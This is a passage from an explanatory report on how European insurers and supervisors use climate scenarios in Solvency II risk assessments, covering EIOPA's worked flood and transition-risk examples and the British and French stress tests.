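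Supervisors can therefore ask an insurer which commitments it will make in the next three years that will still bind it in 2040. An insurer with none has little use for a detailed projection to 2060. One of the scenarios that EIOPA collected before the 2021 opinion came close to this approach, although it was not long-term. The insurer examined how a new government's quick ban on diesel engines in major cities would affect the launch of a new product. The analysis concerned a decision the board was about to take, so the result could influence that decision.

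There is little evidence that long scenarios have changed insurers' decisions. EIOPA wrote in its 2025 monitoring statement that insurers increasingly took climate findings from the ORSA into account in strategic decisions, but it gave no examples.

In the French exercise, insurers projected that they would respond to physical risk mainly by raising premiums, which they can do as claims rise, without a scenario for 2050. Many European insurers had also ruled out insuring coal before they ran long scenarios. In investment, the French long-term result was a loss of 3.5% by 2050, which is spread over about 25 years and is unlikely to change an investment committee's decisions. The short-term scenario produced a loss of 13% within a year, which would. This gives some reason to think that scenarios of a near-term climate shock affect decisions more than scenarios of a distant one. Short-term scenarios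 may even be a better way to reduce long-term exposure, because an insurer that sells its coal bonds for fear of a carbon tax next year no longer holds them in 2040.

EIOPA's statement does not mention pay, though a link between pay and insurers' scenarios would be strong evidence. Solvency II's delegated regulation requires insurers to defer a substantial part of senior managers' bonuses for at least three years. This discourages managers from taking risks that go wrong quickly, but a manager who receives the last instalment in 2030 loses none of that bonus if a loan fails in 2055.

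An insurer could link long horizons to short planning periods by tying part of its bonuses to yearly progress towards the targets that its sustainability plans must contain from 2027. To judge whether the scenarios have changed decisions, it would be better to check whether insurers use them to set those targets, and whether anyone's pay depends on meeting the targets, than to count the ORSAs that contain a scenario.

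## Turning a climate pathway into a balance-sheet effect

An insurer can tie a target or a bonus to a climate scenario only if it knows what the scenario would cost. Climate scientists publish their results in degrees, millimetres of rain and tonnes of carbon dioxide, so someone has to convert them into euros. EIOPA's *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (2022) works through the conversion with examples.

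The guidance is optional. Lowet (2022), in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA*, wrote that stakeholders wanted the assessment to remain the insurer's own. The worked figures below come from the December 2021 draft.

### Two invented insurers

EIOPA needed balance sheets it could publish, so it built two fictional insurers from the data that insurers report to their supervisors. For the property insurer, it took the 20 small and medium-sized firms with the highest natural catastrophe risk relative to their basic capital requirement, then averaged and rounded their figures. This insurer collects about €20 million in premiums a year and has assets of €64 million and liabilities of €25 million. The life insurer is an average of five firms with many investments in climate-sensitive sectors, scaled so that the investments total €100 million. Both are more exposed than a typical European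 insurer, so their results don't represent the market.

Once an insurer decides that a climate risk is material, it defines a scenario, works out what that scenario means for physical and transition risk, and estimates the resulting financial losses.

### Choosing a pathway

For physical risk, EIOPA starts from the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which climate scientists use to describe how much greenhouse gas the atmosphere might contain up to 2100. The number in each pathway's name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre.

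| Pathway | What happens to emissions | Paris Agreement limit of 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| RCP 2.6 | Peak around 2020, below zero before 2100 | Met |
| RCP 4.5 | Rise slightly, then fall from about 2040 | Missed |
| RCP 6.0 | Peak around 2060 | Missed |
| RCP 8.5 | No new policies to cut them | Missed by a wide margin |

Both ends of this range are out of date. RCP 2.6 assumes that global emissions peaked around 2020, which did not happen. RCP 8.5 leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100 in most climate models, while the European Commission expects around 3°C under current commitments. An insurer can still use RCP 8.5 as a severe case, but should not present it to its board as business as usual, which is roughly how the draft describes it.

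The draft is also inconsistent about RCP 4.5. In its description of the pathways, warming under RCP 4.5 exceeds 2°C, but one of its flood examples uses RCP 4.5 as the scenario in which warming stays below 2°C. An insurer that copied the example could wrongly think it had covered the below-2°C scenario that Article 45a requires. Only RCP 2.6 clearly qualifies among the four pathways.

RCPs don't describe how people will live. A flood in 2050 costs more if a town has built 500 new houses by the river, whatever the concentration of carbon dioxide. Researchers therefore developed five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), storylines about population, economic growth and politics. In one, countries turn to sustainable development; in another, nationalism leads them to neglect the environment; in a third, the world grows rich on fossil fuels. Newer climate models combine the SSPs with the concentration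 levels, so an insurer that buys recent climate data will usually find an SSP in the label.

Transition risk depends less on the final temperature than on the path governments take to reach it. The NGFS, a network of central banks, sorts its scenarios into four groups. In an orderly transition, governments act early and gradually. In a disorderly one, they act late or abruptly. In a "hot house world", they do little more than they do now, and in "too little too late", their action is both late and insufficient. EIOPA advises insurers to consider the speed of the transition as well as the amount of warming when they choose scenarios, since a sudden transition is likely to cause larger losses than a smooth one.

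These scenarios include economic figures that an insurer can use. In the delayed transition scenario that the French supervisor built on NGFS data for its pilot exercise, the carbon price rises from $14 a tonne in 2030 to $704 in 2050. The annual carbon bill of a company that emits a million tonnes a year would rise by $690 million unless the company cut its emissions.

### From rainfall to claims

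Physical risk is calculated with a chain of models, each using the previous one's output. The first, a general circulation model, simulates the climate from the laws of physics and projects how an emissions pathway would change temperature, wind and rainfall over large areas. Regional models add local detail, and a hydrological model converts the rainfall into the depth of water in particular places. A damage function estimates what that depth of water does to a building, and the policy terms determine how much of the damage the insurer pays.

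An insurer that applied the percentage change in rainfall or water depth directly to its claims would get the wrong answer, because the percentage changes at each step from hazard to claim. Suppose a typical flood in the valley insurer's area now puts half a metre of water into a house and causes €18,000 of damage, and a hotter climate raises this to a metre and €30,000. The policyholder pays the first €3,000, so the claim rises from €15,000 to €27,000. The water is 100% deeper, the damage is 67% higher and the claim is 80% higher.

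Catastrophe models cover the later links in the chain. A flood model simulates many thousands of possible years of floods and calculates the loss on the insured buildings in each. The average annual loss across these years matters most for pricing. The 1-in-200 loss, which the insurer has a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year, matters most for capital because Solvency II sets the SCR at the same probability.

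To account for climate change, RMS, a firm that sells such models, adjusted its European flood model using projected changes in daily maximum rainfall. It then ran the model on a sample of buildings that resembled the portfolio of EIOPA's invented property insurer. The model covers flooding from rivers and from rain that collects on the ground, and it allows for the rise in repair costs when a whole region needs builders at once. The table shows how much losses grow compared with the present climate.

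| | RCP 2.6, 2030 | RCP 2.6, 2050 | RCP 8.5, 2030 | RCP 8.5, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | +11.8% | +20.9% | +20.5% | +64.3% |
| 1-in-75 loss | +15.2% | +28.3% | +27.1% | +92.3% |
| 1-in-200 loss | +14.5% | +27.7% | +24.5% | +76.4% |
| 1-in-500 loss | +9.9% | +10.9% | +17.0% | +43.1% |

The invented insurer's capital requirement for floods, before reinsurance, is about €10 million. Under RCP 8.5 in 2050 it would be 10 × 1.764, or €17.64 million. If the insurer used the change in the average annual loss instead, it would get €16.43 million and understate the requirement by about €1.2 million.

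The two measures differ because a warmer climate does not worsen all floods by the same proportion. In this example the increase is largest for floods that occur about once in 75 years and much smaller for the rarest floods, perhaps because those already reach most of the buildings that can flood. Another portfolio could show a different pattern, so an insurer can't correct an average with a standard percentage.

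### Other routes to the same number

Catastrophe models usually require a paid licence, which small insurers may not have, so EIOPA repeated the flood example with two free sources. The NGFS Climate Impact Explorer is an online tool that shows how flood damage changes by country, year and pathway. PESETA IV, a study by the European Commission's research centre, estimates flood damage in Europe at different levels of warming. With each source, EIOPA multiplied the insurer's flood requirement in each country by the projected growth in that country's annual damage, the same shortcut as in the Finnish and Swedish example.

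The table compares the results in millions of euros, starting from about 10. The last row applies the catastrophe model's change in average annual loss.

| Method | Year | Milder scenario | Hotter scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Impact Explorer | 2040 | 14 (RCP 2.6) | 18 (RCP 8.5) |
| PESETA IV | 2050 | 20 (1.5°C) | 28 (2°C) |
| Catastrophe model, 1-in-200 loss | 2050 | 12.8 (RCP 2.6) | 17.6 (RCP 8.5) |
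| Catastrophe model, average loss | 2050 | 12.1 (RCP 2.6) | 16.4 (RCP 8.5) |

The draft gives the Explorer's starting figure as about €10 million in the text but €11.5 million in a table. The €10 million figure fits better. The Explorer's mildest result, €12 million in 2030, is only 4% above €11.5 million, even though it includes a 22% rise in flood damage in Germany, by far the largest part of the portfolio.

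PESETA IV gives a higher figure for 1.5°C of warming than the catastrophe model gives for RCP 8.5. Warming can't explain the difference, because RCP 8.5 reaches roughly 2°C around 2050. The choice between an average and a 1-in-200 loss also explains little, since it changed the catastrophe model's result by only €1.2 million.

The most likely reason is that the methods assume different economies. PESETA IV estimates damage to the economy of 2050, which will have more buildings, and more expensive ones. The catastrophe model uses the insurer's present portfolio, and the Explorer holds the economy at its 2005 size. If the invented insurer's sums insured grew by 50% by 2050, or about 1.4% a year, the catastrophe model's €17.6 million would become €26.5 million, close to the figure from PESETA IV.

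An insurer whose portfolio grows by half will also collect more premiums and probably hold more capital. Comparing a capital requirement for the economy of 2050 with the own funds of 2026 therefore makes the insurer look weaker than the scenario implies. The insurer should either project both to 2050 or keep both at today's size.

The methods also differ in what they cover. National damage figures include roads, factories and houses without insurance, and the Explorer counts only river floods. A catastrophe model can use the address of each insured building. If an insurer's customers live on high ground, its requirement would rise with the national average if it used the free sources, but hardly at all if it used the model.

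Short horizons also make results harder to interpret. According to the Explorer, flood damage in France under RCP 2.6 is 7% below its 2020 level in 2030 and 10% above it in 2040. The draft warns that short-term movements like this can come from natural variation in the weather. By 2040, the increase for Poland is 70% under RCP 2.6 and 271% under RCP 8.5, compared with 32% and 78% for Germany, so the pathway matters far more for Poland.

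EIOPA also tried to reuse a stress test that the British supervisor had run in 2019, but gave up. The test's figures applied only to Britain and the United States, where the fictional insurer has little or no business. Most of them concerned sea-level rise, subsidence and freezing, which the insurer doesn't cover. The one usable figure was an increase in surface water after heavy rain, and EIOPA would still have needed a catastrophe model to convert it into claims.

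### From one risk to the solvency ratio

The flood requirement is only part of the SCR. Solvency II allows for diversification when it combines the requirements for different risks, because an insurer's risks rarely all cause losses in the same year.

Suppose that the valley insurer, with own funds of €200 million and an SCR of €125 million, has a flood requirement of €40 million. If floods are independent of its other risks, the SCR is the square root of the sum of the squared requirements, so the requirement for its other risks together is €118.4 million (40² + 118.4² = 125²). A 76.4% increase raises the flood requirement to €70.6 million and the SCR to about €138 million. The solvency ratio falls from 160% to 145%. Adding the extra €30.6 million directly to the SCR would give a ratio of 129%.

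Other catastrophes may not change at all. The invented property insurer covers €8.5 billion of German property against windstorms and €3 billion against floods. EIOPA's *Methodological paper potential inclusion of climate change in the natcat standard formula* (2021) found little evidence so far that climate change affects European windstorms, so the insurer scales up its flood requirement and leaves its larger windstorm requirement unchanged. This is reasonable on present evidence, but a new finding on storms would change the result more than any refinement of the flood calculation.

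### Which investments a transition would hurt

To estimate transition risk, an insurer first needs to know what the companies it invests in do. The simplest method uses the industry codes that insurers already report for each investment. The economist Stefano Battiston and colleagues grouped these codes into six sectors that climate policy is likely to affect, such as fossil fuels, utilities and transport. EIOPA applied the grouping to the life insurer's €66.1 million of corporate bonds and found that 23.6% were in these sectors. Another 30.7% were from financial companies, which could suffer indirectly through their own loans and investments.

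An industry code can mislead, because a wind farm and a coal plant may have the same one. PACTA, a free tool from the research organisation 2° Investing Initiative, takes an insurer's list of shares and bonds and links each to the issuer's physical production, such as the power stations it owns. It covers eight sectors that produce more than three quarters of global emissions, and compares the companies' production plans for the next five years with what a given climate scenario would require.

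The fictional life insurer owns shares in only four companies, one of them an energy company. Under the industry codes, about 21% of its shares are in fossil fuels. PACTA classed a similar proportion as electricity generation, almost 80% of it low-carbon, and the energy company planned to cut its coal power faster than the benchmark. The insurer's bonds looked worse because the issuers planned to produce more electricity from gas than a scenario in line with the Paris Agreement allows.

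A company whose plans don't match a scenario will not necessarily lose money, so an insurer still has to estimate how the scenario would affect the price of its investment. The timing has a large effect. For example, if an electricity company would earn €100 million a year for another 20 years, half of it from coal, those profits are worth about €1,060 million today at a discount rate of 7%. If the government announces that coal plants must close in 5 years, the value falls by 31%. If they must close in 15 years, it falls by 7%. In both cases the price should fall when investors learn of the decision, long before the plants close.

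EIOPA's *Sensitivity analysis climate change transition risks* (2020) applied this kind of reasoning to European insurers' actual holdings. It linked their shares and corporate bonds, including those held through investment funds, to individual firms, technologies and production. It then estimated how prices would react to a "late and sudden" policy shock. Insurers can use these estimated price changes in their own ORSAs, as the guidance suggests, but they are averages for types of company and may not suit a portfolio with four shares.

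A company's bonds usually lose less than its shares, because the company owes bondholders a fixed sum and shareholders bear losses first. Bond prices fall when investors demand a higher spread, which is the extra yield over a safe bond. The percentage loss is roughly the increase in the spread multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure of how long the investor waits for the money. With a duration of 10 years, a spread increase of one percentage point reduces the price by about 10%.

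The consultancy Milliman, in *Developing climate risk scenarios for Solvency II ORSA* (2022), expects losses on assets to appear mainly in share prices and recommends including them in the equity shock of an ORSA scenario. Share prices may change more than bond prices, but insurers hold far more bonds than shares, so a life insurer's bonds can lose more in total.

### A combined stress on the life insurer

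For the life insurer, EIOPA suggests a combined stress with three shocks. Shares in climate-sensitive sectors fall, spreads on bonds in those sectors rise, and more policyholders die from the effects of a hotter climate. The insurer recalculates its solvency ratio after the shocks and compares it with the original. EIOPA leaves the size of the shocks to expert judgement or existing stress tests and doesn't give a result.

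The calculation below uses EIOPA's balance sheet, on which assets exceed liabilities by €17.6 million. The shocks are invented, as is the SCR of €11 million, which gives a solvency ratio of 160%.

| Shock | Holding (€ million) | Loss (€ million) | Solvency ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel shares fall by 40% | 2.6 | 1.04 | 151% |
| Shares in financial companies fall by 10% | 4.9 | 0.49 | 146% |
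| Spreads on climate-sensitive bonds rise by 1 point | 15.7 | 1.57 | 132% |
| Spreads on financial companies' bonds rise by 0.25 points | 20.3 | 0.51 | 127% |
| Higher mortality raises provisions for term life policies by 10% | 5.5 | 0.55 | 122% |

The fall in share prices costs €1.53 million, which reduces own funds to €16.07 million and the solvency ratio to 146%. The loss on the bonds is then larger than the loss on the shares, even though bond prices fall much less. A full calculation would also update the SCR, which changes with the value of the investments.

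The 122% figure is probably too low for this insurer. Most of its policies are with-profit contracts, under which customers share in the investment returns, so lower returns would reduce future bonuses. If customers bore half of the investment losses, the ratio would fall only to about 139%. The policies' guaranteed minimum return limits how much of the losses the insurer can pass on, especially in the worst scenarios.

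The table also treats all five shocks as simultaneous. In its example, EIOPA expects the transition shock after about 5 years and the increase in mortality after about 20, so the insurer would have time to rebuild its capital in between. If the insurer reports only the combined result, its board can't see this timing or tell which shock did the damage. Listing the shocks one by one, as above, shows the damage from each but not the timing. It takes almost no extra work, although in a more realistic model the order of the list affects the loss attributed to each shock.

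### What the calculations leave out

Most of the flood calculations ignore reinsurance, and it is hard to guess whether this overstates or understates the effect on the insurer. Suppose the invented property insurer pays the first €4 million of a flood loss and its reinsurer pays the next €8 million. The insurer's share of a €10 million loss is then €4 million. If the loss grows to €17.64 million, the reinsurer's cover runs out at €12 million and the insurer pays €9.64 million. The loss before reinsurance rises by 76%, but the insurer's own share rises by 141%. If the cover extended to €20 million, the insurer's share would stay at €4 million.

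They also ignore new business. The invented property insurer wants to sell more catastrophe cover, yet every flood estimate starts from its current policies, all of which it will have renewed or replaced many times by 2050. PACTA's projections likewise assume that the insurer keeps the same investments. AMICE (2021), representing mutual insurers, pointed out that climate change is gradual and that insurers can adjust their premiums, reinsurance and investments along the way.

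An insurer can include its own reactions in its projections, but this is difficult. The French supervisor's pilot exercise required insurers to keep their balance sheets fixed until 2025. After that they could raise premiums, change their reinsurance, move their investments or leave a line of business. EIOPA noted that many insurers' models can project a balance sheet over five or ten years, but few can do so over 30. Generous assumptions about future reactions can also remove the whole loss on paper, for example if an insurer assumes it will leave every threatened area before the floods arrive.

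Such plans may fail if other firms have the same ones. An insurer that expects to sell €10 million of coal bonds at a 5% loss may lose 15% if all the other holders are selling too. Economists call this a second-round effect. *Methodological principles of insurance stress testing climate change component* (2022), EIOPA's manual for climate stress tests, handles these effects with a qualitative questionnaire. This is sensible, since no single insurer can calculate what its competitors will do, but the losses left out of the calculation could be among the largest.

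The guidance lists lawsuits as a risk that insurers should consider but leaves them out of the worked scenarios. One method in the draft puts a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a company emits above its climate benchmark before a court rules against it. The price is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that one more tonne does to the world. A company that exceeded its benchmark by 2 million tonnes a year for five years would owe €1 billion at €100 a tonne. An insurer with 0.1% of its shares would lose up to €1 million.

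The method makes the severe assumption that courts will make companies pay the full damage. It also covers only the insurer's investments. An insurer that sells liability cover to company directors would need to estimate how many of them will be sued by investors. According to figures quoted by EIOPA, the number of climate lawsuits worldwide rose from 884 in 2017 to 1,550 in mid-2020. These totals include climate cases of every kind, so an insurer can't derive its future claims from them.

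The combined stress on the life insurer covers both sides of the balance sheet, but the property insurer's scenarios cover only its flood claims. The property insurer also owns €13 million of shares and €11.4 million of corporate bonds, and the companies that issued them could suffer in the same floods as its customers. An insurer that analysed its claims and investments separately and reported only the larger loss would miss this overlap.

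### What insurers use now

Insurers were using the NGFS scenarios, among other reference scenarios, when EIOPA published its monitoring results in July 2025. The NGFS scenarios are convenient because they are free and include economic variables such as carbon prices, which RCPs lack. They also make it easier for insurers to compare their results with those of banks and of the supervisors' own exercises.

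Consultancies sell methods for the rest of the calculation. Hernandez (2024) presents one from the firm Management Solutions that combines NGFS transition scenarios, including Net Zero 2050, Below 2°C and Delayed Transition, with data on physical risk and turns them into shocks to shares, bonds, property cover and life cover. Insurers can use the same results in the ORSA, climate disclosures and internal reports, which saves work. But an insurer that ran only those three scenarios would not meet Article 45a, because all of them limit warming and the directive also requires a scenario with warming well above 2°C.

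Catastrophe models remain the main tool for assessing physical risk and also influence the ordinary capital requirement. The Italian consultancy iason (2026) explains that the standard formula's natural catastrophe factors come from the models' 1-in-200 losses. The formula multiplies these factors by the sums insured, so it does not automatically reflect flood protection that a customer has added to a house. An insurer that uses the same model for its prices, its capital and its climate scenarios has no independent check on any of them.

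The capital factors also change over time. Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Insurers May Face New Capital Rules for Climate Risk* (2025) reported that EIOPA had sent the Commission a proposal for new factors and has to reassess them every five years. Climate change that has already happened will therefore enter the SCR gradually, and insurers could count it twice. Suppose new factors raise the invented insurer's flood requirement from €10 million to €11.5 million by 2030. If the insurer then applied the old 76.4% increase, its requirement for 2050 would be €20.3 million instead of €17.6 million. It should apply only the remaining 53% increase.

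A change of tool can be similarly misleading. If an insurer used PESETA IV in 2027 and bought a catastrophe model in 2030, its estimated flood requirement for 2050 could fall from €28 million to €17.6 million with no change in the climate or its portfolio. At the three-yearly review under Article 45a, the insurer can run the old scenario through the new tool so that the board can separate the effect of the method from any real change in the risk.

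## Who designs the scenario, the supervisor or the firm

The result of a climate scenario depends heavily on the pathway, the model and the insurer's assumed reactions, so it matters who chooses them. In a supervisor's exercise, every participating firm runs the same scenario from the same starting date, so the supervisor can compare and add up the results. In the ORSA, each insurer picks scenarios that suit its own exposure.

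Designs can also be mixed. A supervisor can specify only future conditions, such as warming, rainfall and the carbon price, and let each firm calculate its own losses. It can also set the loss on each type of asset, or do the whole calculation itself from data it already holds.

### The case for each design

A common scenario lets the supervisor compare firms. If the same flood costs one insurer 5% of its own funds and a similar insurer 20%, the supervisor knows which of them to question. If each firm designs its own flood, the gap may come from the floods rather than the firms. A common scenario also helps the supervisor see what happens when many firms react at once. One insurer can reasonably leave a flood-prone town, but if they all do, nobody there can buy cover, and the supervisor could not see this from any single ORSA. Finally, a common scenario guards against firms choosing scenarios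 that suit them. The valley insurer depends on its reinsurance, and if it designed its own scenarios, it could run two respectable ones in which reinsurance never becomes scarce.

An insurer that designs its own scenario can fit it to its own risks. In the short-term scenario of the French supervisor, ACPR, heavy floods in southern France make a dam fail. An insurer with all its customers in Brittany would learn something from the fall in markets that follows, but nothing about its own flood risk. A board also has to defend a scenario it chose, but can treat one it was given as a form to fill in. Finally, if every firm uses the supervisor's scenario, they all miss anything important that it leaves out. This is a real possibility, because the French and British supervisors both built their long-term scenarios on those of the NGFS.

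### Britain's prescribed losses, 2019

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British insurers, added three climate scenarios to its insurance stress test in 2019. The PRA's *General insurance stress test 2019 scenario specification guidelines and instructions* sets out the scenarios and the size of each shock.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
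|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | Below 2°C | Well below 2°C | Above 4°C by 2100 |
| Transition | Sudden | Orderly, carbon-neutral by 2050 | None |
| Date the shocks represent | 2022 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Transition loss on shares in coal-fired power | 65% | 55% | None |
| Extra surface water after heavy rain in the UK | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Rise in average storm-tide sea level, UK | 2 cm | 10 cm | 50 cm |

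Insurers applied all the shocks at once to their balance sheets as of 31 December 2018, whatever year the shocks represented. This made the calculations easy and the results uniform, at least in theory. The PRA said it wanted to prompt discussion of how insurers' business might have to adapt, and was not testing whether they had enough capital.

One of the PRA's simplifications mattered far more than the choice between a sudden and an orderly transition. The PRA told insurers to assume that the percentage loss on a corporate bond would be 15% of that on the same company's shares. On €40 million of bonds in a coal-fired power company, scenario A would cost €3.9 million and scenario B €3.3 million. Using 30% instead of 15% would have doubled both losses.

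In the PRA's letter to the participating firms, *Insurance Stress Test 2019 and Covid-19 stress testing*, Gerken and Sweeney (2020) acknowledged that such design choices had influenced the results too much. They also declined to publish market totals, because these would largely have reflected differences in firms' capabilities. Insurers varied widely in how well they could sort their investments by sector, and many could not adapt their catastrophe models to a future climate. In many firms, one team, such as the risk department, had done the work with hardly any input from the rest of the business.

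The main benefit of a common scenario is that a supervisor can add up the results, and that was therefore not achieved. Gerken and Sweeney expected boards to decide whether the findings applied to their firm and to send their supervisors an action plan, but allowed extra time because of the pandemic.

### The two French exercises

ACPR prescribed less in its pilot, which ran from July 2020 to April 2021. It supplied the scenarios and the main assumptions, and the firms calculated the effects. Nine banking groups and 15 insurance groups volunteered, and the insurers held 75% of their sector's balance sheet. They worked through three transition scenarios and one physical scenario, based on RCP 8.5, over a 30-year horizon.

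ACPR's *A first assessment of financial risks stemming from climate change* (2021) describes the exposure of French banks and insurers as "moderate" overall, but warns that none of the scenarios included a recession before 2050, although stress tests usually include one. Even the adverse scenarios only slowed economic growth. The transition scenarios also differed little from one another. ACPR had noticed this beforehand and added a sudden transition to the two scenarios it took from the NGFS, but participants still found the differences small. Insurers were used to modelling extreme shocks and had trouble with smooth changes over decades.

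Supervisors can therefore design scenarios that are too mild, which reassures the whole market at once. ACPR reports that its pilot also led firms to form teams across departments and debate the limits of their models, and that some committed more staff to the work. This account is probably favourable because ACPR was describing its own exercise.

In the second exercise, which ran from 2022 to 2024 and covered only insurers, ACPR added a five-year scenario to the long-term ones. According to ACPR's *Climate stress-test* (2024), insurers had asked for a period closer to that of their strategic planning. Their request made the exercise harsher. In the five-year scenario, droughts in 2023 and 2024 are followed by a flood and a dam failure in 2025, which convince investors that governments will tighten climate policy, and markets fall abruptly. Insurers had to keep their balance sheets fixed.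 The market's solvency ratio fell 60 points, from 230% to 170%, still well above the legal requirement, and financial losses contributed more to the fall than claims did.

Insurers could change their business in the long-term scenarios, which should have made them show how they would adapt, but most changed little. They made limited use of options such as leaving the most exposed areas. Fossil fuel and property investments lost the most value, yet insurers seemed reluctant to move their money. ACPR objected that portfolio choices made today, not those made in 30 years, will shape the climate in the second half of the century.

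The second exercise also filled a gap in the pilot. In 2021 insurers had thought that higher premiums could fully offset the rise in claims. This time ACPR asked them what would happen to customers who could not pay, or whom no insurer would cover. The insurers expected large differences between areas and planned measures to support policyholders, such as a discount for farmers who protect their crops against drought.

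### The Bank of England's three futures

The Bank of England launched its Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario in June 2021 for the largest British banks and insurers. The insurers included five life companies with about 65% of the British life market, general insurers with about 60% of the general insurance market, and ten Lloyd's syndicates. The Bank set three 30-year scenarios and let the firms choose their methods, partly so that they would develop their own skills. It published the results in *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022).

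| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Ambitious from the start | Delayed by ten years, then abrupt | No new policy |
| Warming in 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Fall in insurers' assets | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The Bank's hottest scenario reaches 3.3°C of warming by 2050. Scientists would expect that only later in the century, but the Bank moved it forward to fit the damage into 30 years. It also took the pathway from the hot end of the projections. Few insurers would choose such a scenario for their own ORSA, because a board member would point out that the date is wrong. A supervisor can openly set an artificial scenario.

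Insurers expected average yearly claims on their British business to rise by about 50% in this scenario. The Bank's staff reworked the estimate with more cautious assumptions and concluded that the increase could be up to four times as large, which would triple claims. One reason was that many firms could not adjust the models they had bought from outside suppliers to match the prescribed flood conditions. Firms that did typically reported much higher losses. This is strong evidence against relying on an insurer's first estimate, and the Bank could find it only because all the insurers had modelled the same scenario.

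The investment results support the same conclusion. Life insurers' estimates varied widely. When staff applied one method to all of them, the range narrowed, and the possible losses in the two worse scenarios were about 50% higher than the firms had reported. The Bank got more varied estimates by letting insurers choose their methods, but it had to do extra work to make them comparable.

Adding up the insurers' answers produced findings that no single insurer's ORSA could contain. About 7% of the households that the participating insurers cover might have to go without insurance in the hottest scenario. Life insurers' investments would lose about £200 billion. Shareholders would bear only about £20 billion of that, and the rest would fall on policyholders or be absorbed elsewhere on the balance sheet, which helps explain why firms did not see the losses as a threat to their solvency.

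The Bank also gave general insurers seven hypothetical climate lawsuits and asked which of their policies would pay. Many had never tried to gather this information across their products. An insurer choosing its own scenarios would probably have started with floods instead. Insurance for company directors was the most exposed. Insurers usually share large policies, each covering £2 million to £7.5 million, so an insurer with a £5 million share in 200 policies could owe £1 billion if all paid in full.

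The firms' plans were the weak part. Banks and insurers mostly answered all three scenarios with the net-zero plans they already had, instead of tailoring them to whether the world warmed by 1.8°C or 3.3°C. The Bank partly blamed uncertainty about climate policy, which made it hard for firms to work out how they would react.

The Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements, and gave each firm individual feedback. Around half of the participating insurers had already included climate scenarios in their ORSAs, and some life insurers were building their own models to replace or check those they had bought. Firms' decisions seem to have changed less. *Is your firm's approach to climate scenario analysis in line with the proposed UK regulations?* (Spencer, 2025) reports that when the regulator proposed new expectations in 2025, it still saw little evidence that firms took proper account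 of climate risks in their decisions. That judgement also covers banks and smaller insurers, so it may be unfair to some of the 2021 participants.

### The EU exercise that insurers did not run

In the EU-wide exercise, EIOPA, the banking and securities authorities and the European Central Bank did all the calculations with their own models. They estimated what Fit for 55, the EU's package of laws to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by 55% between 1990 and 2030, could cost the financial system between 2022 and 2030. EIOPA's *Report on fit for 55 climate scenario analysis* (2024) covers 110 banks, 2,331 insurers, 629 occupational pension institutions and about 22,000 investment funds. The insurers must be close to the whole Solvency II market, since EIOPA's earlier ORSA survey implies a total of about 2,240.

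The authorities concluded that transition risk alone is unlikely to threaten financial stability in the scenarios they examined. Combined with an economic downturn, it could increase losses and cause disruption.

This design gives the best comparability and coverage, since one set of models produces every figure and even the smallest insurer is included without having to do any work. But this also means that insurers' risk managers didn't have to find the data and their boards didn't have to decide how they would respond. The European Central Bank's *Transition risk losses alone unlikely to threaten EU financial stability* (2024) calls the exercise a one-off, so insurers also had no next round to prepare for. Supervisors learned what they wanted to know about the system, but the exercise could not have taught an individual insurer much about itself.

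### What the industry objected to

Like the federation Insurance Europe, the mutual insurers' association AMICE wanted insurers to decide for themselves whether to run scenarios in the ORSA, but it argued the point in more detail. Its *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion on the use of climate change risk* (2021) accepts a common scenario for monitoring the whole industry, but not in the ORSA. AMICE argues that standardised scenarios there contradict the principle that the assessment reflects the company's own analysis, though published scenarios could serve as an illustration or a benchmark.

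AMICE also thought a fixed requirement could focus insurers so narrowly that they miss other risks. It considered the existing process sufficient, because insurers continually update their claims models and would notice a changing climate in time. It made an exception only for a "global cascade of tipping points", meaning several abrupt and irreversible climate changes that trigger one another.

The first argument is sound, because a mutual that insures farms has little to gain from an equity shock designed for life insurers. The claim about existing processes is much weaker. The British insurers that relied on unadjusted models in 2021 were among the largest in the market, and they reported lower losses than insurers that had adapted their models.

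In January 2021, three months before the French pilot ended, AMICE cited it as proof that scenarios over several decades bring no useful insight, and saw no value in such a prescribed exercise. ACPR later agreed that the scenarios were too similar and the models unsuited to them, but reported that participants found the exercise relevant. AMICE was probably right to doubt the numerical results but too quick to dismiss the rest of the exercise.

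Lowet quotes EIOPA's advisory group of insurers and other stakeholders, which welcomed guidance "whenever it does not lead to prescriptiveness and standardisation". The group also argued that so many variables affect the climate and its consequences that relying on one or two scenarios can't be wise. This is an equally good argument against a supervisor imposing a single scenario and against an insurer choosing two of its own. It implies that insurers should use more scenarios, which the industry did not want either.

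EIOPA wanted some standardisation of both insurers' scenario parameters and supervisors' practices. But the ORSA is the one part of Solvency II that the law leaves to the insurer's judgement, and a detailed common scenario would have turned it into another stress test.

### Fixing only the temperatures

As a compromise, the opinion and Article 45a fix two temperatures and let the insurer choose the pathway, the dates, the model and its own reactions. A supervisor can then be sure that every insurer with material exposure has considered both a world that limits warming and one that doesn't.

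This lets supervisors ask every insurer the same question, but it does not make the answers comparable. In the Bank of England's exercise, Early Action and Late Action both reach 1.8°C of warming in 2050, so either would count as a scenario below 2°C. But insurers' assets fell by 8% in Early Action and 11% in Late Action, which also included a recession with British unemployment at 8.5%.

Britain has since taken a different approach, though its insurers still write ORSAs after Brexit. The PRA consulted on new climate expectations in April 2025 and published the final version, *SS5/25* (2025), on 3 December. *SS5/25* starts from how a firm will use the analysis. The table compares the EU duty with the British draft, as Spencer describes it.

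| | Article 45a | British draft, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, from January 2027 | Supervisory expectation |
| Common element | Two temperatures | The purpose of each analysis |
| Severity | Left to the insurer | A plausible central case for strategy, severe but plausible losses for risk management and capital |
| Review | At least every three years | For strategy, check at least yearly that the scenario still serves its purpose |
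| Reverse stress test | Not required | Expected |

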